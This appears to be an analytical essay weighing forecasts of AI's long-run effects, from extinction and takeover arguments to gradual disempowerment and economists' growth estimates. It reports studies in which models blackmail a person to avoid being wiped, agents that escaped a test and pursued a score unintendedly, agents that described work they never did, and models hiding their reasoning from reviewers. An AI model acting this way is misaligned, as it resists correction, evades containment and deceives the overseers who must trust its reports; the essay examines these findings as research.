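1. Machines can become far more intelligent than people, and intelligence is what gave humans power over other species.
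2. Engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. They understand the training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve, but not how those numbers produce behavior.
3. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals, but not the goals its trainers had in mind. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans invented contraception.
4. Hardly any of the strange goals that could result are best served by keeping people around. People use matter and energy that the AI could use for something else, and they might build a rival.
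5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, even if nobody can say in advance how.
6. Engineers can't learn by trial and error here, because their methods have to work the first time they face a system that could kill everyone.

If all six are true, nearly every goal that training could produce leads to extinction, and nobody knows how to aim for the exceptions. That would rule out good outcomes as well as moderate ones. But the conclusion applies only to superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone from building it. They think a good outcome is possible, but only if people learn much more first.

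Few AI researchers would dispute the premise that engineers can't read a system's goals off its numbers, and the Hugging Face attack is an example of agents pursuing a score in a way nobody intended. The premises that strange goals lead to extinction and that there is only one try are much more contested. Unlike evolution, developers can test a model, look inside it and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on a system too weak to take over can't show what it would do once it was strong enough. That answer is hard to refute, but it shows only that the tests might mislead, which doesn't justify near-certainty that everyone would die.

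### Karnofsky and the limits of growth

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues from economic history that this could be the most important century ever. In *This Can't Go On*, he supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year. It would double about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

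Growth therefore cannot continue at the present rate forever. Karnofsky describes three possibilities: stagnation, in which growth fades out; explosion, in which it speeds up until it hits the limits; and collapse, which includes extinction. An explosion would be brief, since an economy that doubled every year would reach the limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within about 20 years.

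Some readers objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more materials. Karnofsky responds in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had allowed in his original essay that one atom might somehow support several economies the size of today's world economy, but argued that this would be a more radical change than any in history. Other readers objected that anything a few thousand years away is too distant to matter now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers by imagining an observer billions of years old, to whom today's growth would seem to have only just started.

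That observer would be right to find the present unusual, but the arithmetic only requires a change within the next 82 centuries. If it were equally likely to come in any of them, the chance of it coming in this one would be about 1%. To argue for an earlier change, Karnofsky notes that growth has accelerated over thousands of years, and that a curve the researcher David Roodman fitted to the record reaches infinity this century, meaning that growth would speed up until something stopped it. He acknowledges that the curve's shape is disputed. He also argues that advanced AI could cause such a speed-up by multiplying the number of minds doing research. Elsewhere in the series, in 2021, he put the chance of AI that transformative at more than 10% by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100.

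The calculation alone proves nothing about AI. It also allows for a moderate outcome, because a rich world that stopped growing might be a pleasant place to live. An explosion in growth would be extreme in size, but whether it was good or bad would depend on who or what controlled the new wealth.

### Must an AI's aims be either right or ruinous?

The weakest step in the argument for extreme outcomes is the claim that a superintelligence's aims must be either right or disastrous. Most people have roughly decent aims, and their societies are neither utopias nor disasters. An AI might likewise care about people to some degree and produce a flawed but livable world.

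Yudkowsky's reply, in the 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", is that leaving out one part of what people value can spoil everything else. An AI that accounted for pleasure but not boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. The computer scientist Stuart Russell adds that a system maximizing some quantities will often push quantities left out of its objective to extreme values, if doing so helps it meet that objective. A small omission that does little harm in a weak system could therefore do enormous harm in a powerful one.

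This reply is a stronger argument against a perfect future than for extinction. A superintelligence could keep people alive with a tiny share of its resources, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Paul Christiano has argued that a very slight concern for humans might therefore be enough for an AI to spare them. Yudkowsky answers that the Earth's share of sunlight is equivalent to about $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, and that Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. But people give small sums to causes they care about slightly, so the outcome depends largely on whether training can make an AI care about humans at all.

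If people lived comfortably on Earth while machines controlled the rest of the universe, the outcome would be hard to place on a scale from extremely bad to extremely good. It could count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost most of its potential, but daily life might be as good as it is now or better.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives some evidence on how well good behavior carries over to new situations. The researchers tried to train older Claude models not to misbehave in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that learned a company was about to wipe it could blackmail the person responsible over an affair. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the AI in the examples also explained its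 ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data lowered it to about 1%.

The most useful training data consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, which was quite different from the tests. This data worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, which was 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of that material was about blackmail.

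Other training carried over badly to new situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first learned from different descriptions of their intended behavior. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warned that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may catch fewer lapses by reading it.

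Alignment in current models comes in degrees. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most of them "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. These views are compatible because a model that resists 97% of temptations might have decent values and occasional lapses, or it might have habits that break down in new situations, and a superintelligence would meet many new situations. Kutasov and colleagues themselves say that aligning superintelligent AI is still an unsolved problem.

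Partial success in giving an AI the right aims is most valuable while people can still correct it. Developers can retrain a flawed model many times if it doesn't resist, but they may not get another attempt with one that nobody can stop. The claim that an AI's aims are either right or disastrous is therefore fairly plausible after a sudden intelligence explosion, but much less plausible if AI improves slowly enough for people to find and fix its faults.

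### Losing influence without a takeover

Slow progress has its own dangers. Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes a world in which AI gets very good at achieving whatever people can measure, such as higher profits or lower reported crime, while what they actually want becomes harder to get. Institutions look successful for a while, but people gradually lose the ability to understand or change them. The essay also describes a sudden takeover, but this slower failure could happen without one.

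Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that societies serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because economies and governments depend on human work. About 60% of US national income has gone to labor for over a century, and people spend their wages on what they want, so production follows their preferences. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States funded mainly by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them, and the same might happen in a state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies.

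Competition would drive the change. A firm that kept people in charge would lose to one that let faster and cheaper AI decide, and a country that kept human officers might fear losing to one that didn't. Attempts to fix one part of the problem could worsen another. For example, if the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the government even though it no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent the change.

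Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in government. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the world's resources toward their own ends. A slow process can therefore lead to an extreme outcome, though the decades before it might seem moderate or even prosperous.

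The argument is strongest about incentives and weakest in claiming that people would lose power permanently. People would hold most of the power at the start, and they could tax, regulate or strike before they lost it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A serious public backlash could interrupt it, and the polls suggest that many voters already want restraint. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. That would make a backlash less certain to succeed but wouldn't rule one out. If it partly succeeded, people might keep only some of their influence, and the outcome would be moderate.

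### Good futures that fall far short of the best

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series from the research group Forethought, considers what happens if humanity avoids catastrophe. He thinks it will probably survive this century but achieve only a small part of what was possible. His illustration uses an 80% chance of survival and a future that, given survival, is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Expected value is the product of the two:

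| Case | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Perfect survival | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Perfect flourishing | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future would achieve 10% of its potential value if it does, then achieving all of that value would add 36 times as much expected value as guaranteeing survival. Raising the 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. MacAskill doesn't conclude that preventing extinction matters less, because he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve the long-run future.

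A future worth only 10% as much as the best achievable one could still look wonderful. In an essay in the series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war is over and nature has recovered. They argue that it might still have a serious flaw that hardly anyone noticed, as many past societies did. People might mistreat digital minds, or settle one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as the product of many such factors. If there were ten factors and society achieved 80% on each, the future would have only about 11% of the value it could have had (0.8^10).

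On this view, the fragility of value leads to a different conclusion from Yudkowsky's, since several modest mistakes leave a future far below the best but far better than extinction. However, common-sense utopia is a middle outcome only on MacAskill's scale, and would belong in the top category in the AI Impacts surveys.

MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles, which has a consequence many people will find hard to accept. If common-sense utopia is worth 10% of the best feasible future, then an 11% chance of that future and an 89% chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that it could be wrong to take such a gamble even if its expected value were higher. But by their definition, anyone who thinks the guaranteed utopia is the better prospect must also think it is worth more than 10%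 of the best feasible future.

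## Evidence from history, economics and current use on how large the effects will be

Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies, and most economists expect AI to do the same. Their evidence is more about how large AI's effects will be than whether they will be good or bad, and it comes entirely from technologies that left plenty of work for people to do.

### AI as normal technology

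The best-known case for gradual effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI will take effect slowly and stay under human control, not that its effects will be minor or harmless. Thompson (2026) notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that past technologies brought financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and dangerous workplaces before regulation caught up.

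Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to an economic effect into stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides, which have the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. The last two stages make up diffusion.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
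| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

Faster invention does little to speed up the stages that follow it. For example, a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

Electrification is the standard example of a technology that raised productivity slowly. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings and new ways of managing people. According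 to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's productivity gains also came slowly, appearing only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people confuse access to AI with diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

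These figures are now old. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own software, and that some software companies now write very little code by hand. Its main objection is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about AI. A transformation could take fifty years and still have effects unlike any that electricity had.

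### Keeping control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems without first solving alignment. They argue that control depends on how much power a system has to change its environment, and that people decide how much to give it. A company can limit what a system has access to, monitor what it does and shut it off automatically when something looks wrong. They also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working without it. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

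Chess seems to count against the second argument. For years, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that chess, unlike most work, rewards fast calculation. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections. Their critic points to successes that didn't come simply from speed. AI predicts protein structures far more accurately than people ever managed, and it has found proofs for problems that mathematicians had worked on for years.

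The Hugging Face attack is evidence against the first argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which would give society many chances to step in. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. The attack shows that slow adoption delays harms less reliably than benefits, since a new medicine helps nobody until doctors prescribe it, but an escaped agent can do harm without anyone adopting it. It doesn't show that control is impossible, because a better-sealed test environment might have stopped the agents.

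### Would human-level AI be normal?

"AI as Normal Technology" mostly predicts that human-level AI won't arrive soon or suddenly, though it can read as a prediction that such AI will have moderate effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor made this clearest in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. They wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Their shared definition of "strong AGI" is nearly the same as that of HLMI. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that if companies build and deploy it within a decade, "things would not be normal at all" and the normal-technology view will have failed.

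They disagreed about whether that will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can learn many jobs only by doing them in the real world, which takes time, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. If strong AGI arrives gradually, their framework might still be useful as it develops, but they consider the endpoint too distant to foresee. They therefore don't forecast what HLMI would do once it existed.

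One of the joint forecasts already looks wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's Millennium Prize proof came more than two years before that.

Narayanan and Kapoor now pay more attention to the possibility that AI will improve itself. In 2025 they said little about it because they thought a better technical design couldn't remove obstacles outside the system, though they admitted they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeded. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said their framework is correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a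 research group whose work will include measuring progress toward self-improvement.

The rival camp doubts that slow institutions would hold back human-level AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that its progress has fixed speed limits. There is good reason to doubt these claims for human-level AI. Factories took decades to electrify because people had to redesign them, train for them and learn from mistakes. Human-level AI could do the redesigning itself, and firms could hire it much as they hire people. Courts, regulators and voters could still slow it down.

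### The economists' estimates

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who won that year's Nobel Prize in economics with two colleagues, published the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. His method was to multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each:

1. Earlier research suggested that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of that. This gives 4.6% of tasks (0.20 × 0.23).
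2. In early experiments AI reduced labor costs by about 27%. Labor is a little over half of all costs, so the total saving was about 14%.
3. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% (0.046 × 0.14) over the whole decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are based on the AI of 2023. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the savings came from experiments in which people used chatbots for writing and customer service. AI agents now do whole tasks on their own, which should raise both the share of tasks and the saving on each. If AI affected the full 20% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the gain would be about nine times Acemoglu's figure, but still only 6% over ten years, or about 0.6% a year. The method also leaves out any speed-up in scientific research, which people who expect explosive growth think will produce most of it.

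The economist Charles Jones explains why even very capable AI might have limited effects. Suppose developing a product takes ten days, five for design and five for testing. If AI makes the design instant, the whole process still takes five days. AI has become infinitely faster at half of the work, but the company is only twice as fast. The general rule is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the original time that remains)

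A process that takes 10% of its original time is ten times as fast, and one that takes 1% is a hundred times as fast. The slowest steps therefore limit how fast the whole process can go. In medicine, these might be clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI finds promising drugs. Kapoor and colleagues use this example but don't treat trials as a fixed limit, since regulators and scientists could find ways to make testing faster.

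Jones's argument is strongest when AI can do most tasks but not all of them. HLMI can by definition do all of them, so no step would have to wait for a human worker unless the law required one. Physical processes, such as growing crops or watching a patient for side effects, would still take time. Past automation always left some of the work to people, so it is hard to estimate from it how much these remaining limits would slow growth.

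### Growth forecasts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%, compared with 1.7–2.0% in typical official and private forecasts. Economists predicted this small increase even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

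They also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly, in a scenario much like the one in the expert panel's forecasts of catastrophe. In their scenario, AI in 2030 does years of research in days and controls robots that can help in any home or factory, although people might still be slow to adopt it.

| Forecast for the US | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth, all things considered (every group) | 2.5% a year |
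| Growth if AI progress is rapid (economists) | 3.5% a year |
| Growth if AI progress is rapid (experts overall) | About 4% a year |
| Share of adults working or looking for work by 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 55%, down from 62% |

An economy growing 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, and one growing 3.5% doubles in about 20. The experts attributed about 10 million lost jobs, roughly half of the fall in the workforce, to AI. These would be large changes, but the United States grew at similar rates after the Second World War.

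This is the best evidence that economists expect moderate effects even from something close to human-level AI. But the medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. Economists' forecasts vary much more in the rapid scenario, and Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Some published estimates are far higher. The working paper describes a 2024 review in which Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labor. In Korinek's model of an economy after AGI, growth is above 18% a year, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

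The 3.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the scenario it belongs to. If AI could do years of research in days and robots could work anywhere, something would have to hold growth close to its postwar rate for decades. Regulation, slow adoption and Jones's bottlenecks might hold it there, but the economists would need to be confident that those obstacles will last until 2050.

### Hanson on growth without a takeover

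Robin Hanson expects much faster growth than the Chicago forecasters do, but he rejects the idea that one AI system will suddenly take over. He divides economic history into three eras, in which the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years (foraging), 1,000 years (farming) and 15 years (industry). If a new era sped growth up by a similar factor, the economy would double every few weeks or months.

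Hanson bases his point about power on how those transitions happened. No single tribe invented farming and conquered the world with it, and although Britain industrialized first, other countries caught up. The new methods spread through trade, imitation and theft. He expects AI to spread the same way, which should prevent any small, isolated project from overtaking the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky replied in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson that past growth came from better tools and more knowledge, while farmers and factory owners had the same kind of brain as foragers. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the mind that does the inventing, so we can't predict from earlier eras how fast that would go. He thought the evolution of humans was a better comparison. Fairly modest changes to the brain gave one species of ape power over all the others, and chimpanzees couldn't catch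 up by trading with us.

So far the AI industry looks more like what Hanson described. Several companies have models of similar ability, they learn from each other's published work, and none of their systems came from a small team working in isolation. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI does the research without people, and no company has reached that point. Hanson's view also doesn't imply a moderate outcome, because an economy that doubled every month would transform human life, for better or worse, even if thousands of competing firms ran it.

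### What AI had changed by late 2026

The clearest sign of faster progress comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

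By Jones's arithmetic, AI could double the speed of research by making half of the work instant while people did the other half at their usual pace. That would be a big effect, but not yet an intelligence explosion. Both camps in the Asterisk text expected partial automation to speed up research to some extent. They would disagree about whether progress keeps accelerating as AI takes over the remaining half, or whether that half turns out to be much harder.

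AI did badly on tests of that remaining half in the autumn of 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models hadn't seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents write 135 follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the follow-ups met all the conditions set by the scientists whose work they extended, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

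By OpenAI's own figures, its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). AI thus appears much better at research tasks with a clear measure of success than at deciding what to study and judging whether the results are good. This gap might close quickly, and the proofs in mathematics show how much AI can do when a computer can check the answer.

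Informed people now disagree less about self-improvement than the labels "normal" and "abnormal" suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 podcast introduced by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but even he thought the odds high enough that society needs a plan.

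Jobs may have started to change too. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if its pre-pandemic trend had continued (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This happened because companies hired fewer white-collar workers, not because they laid more off.

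The report names AI only as a possible cause, and the timing gives some reason to doubt it. Few companies were making much use of AI in April 2023. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Earlier studies also give mixed evidence on whether AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI. Karger and colleagues, who review both studies, conclude that AI's effect on the whole economy is still hard to separate from ordinary ups and downs.

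Productivity figures show even less of an effect. Researchers estimated from Americans' use of generative AI in 2024 that it raised labor productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which could be barely noticeable or substantial. Thompson wrote in May 2026 that economic growth was average and unemployment still below 5%. The effect of computers on productivity was also hard to find in the statistics for years after they became common in offices. We would therefore expect weak figures early on, whether AI's effects turn out to be similar to electricity's or much larger.

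### Why human-level AI might break the pattern

The history of horses in the United States shows the risk of extrapolating from the past. Railways took over long journeys in the nineteenth century, but the number of horses kept growing because people needed them to carry goods to and from the stations. By 1900, decades of evidence suggested that machines create more work for horses. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over the remaining work, and the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

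The evidence from electricity, computers and current AI is a good guide only as long as people remain better than machines at some valuable work, which on current evidence they still are. HLMI would do all of that work better and more cheaply. Unlike horses, though, people own the machines, vote and make the laws. Whether they would keep those advantages once nobody needed their labor is a political question that we can't answer with growth statistics.
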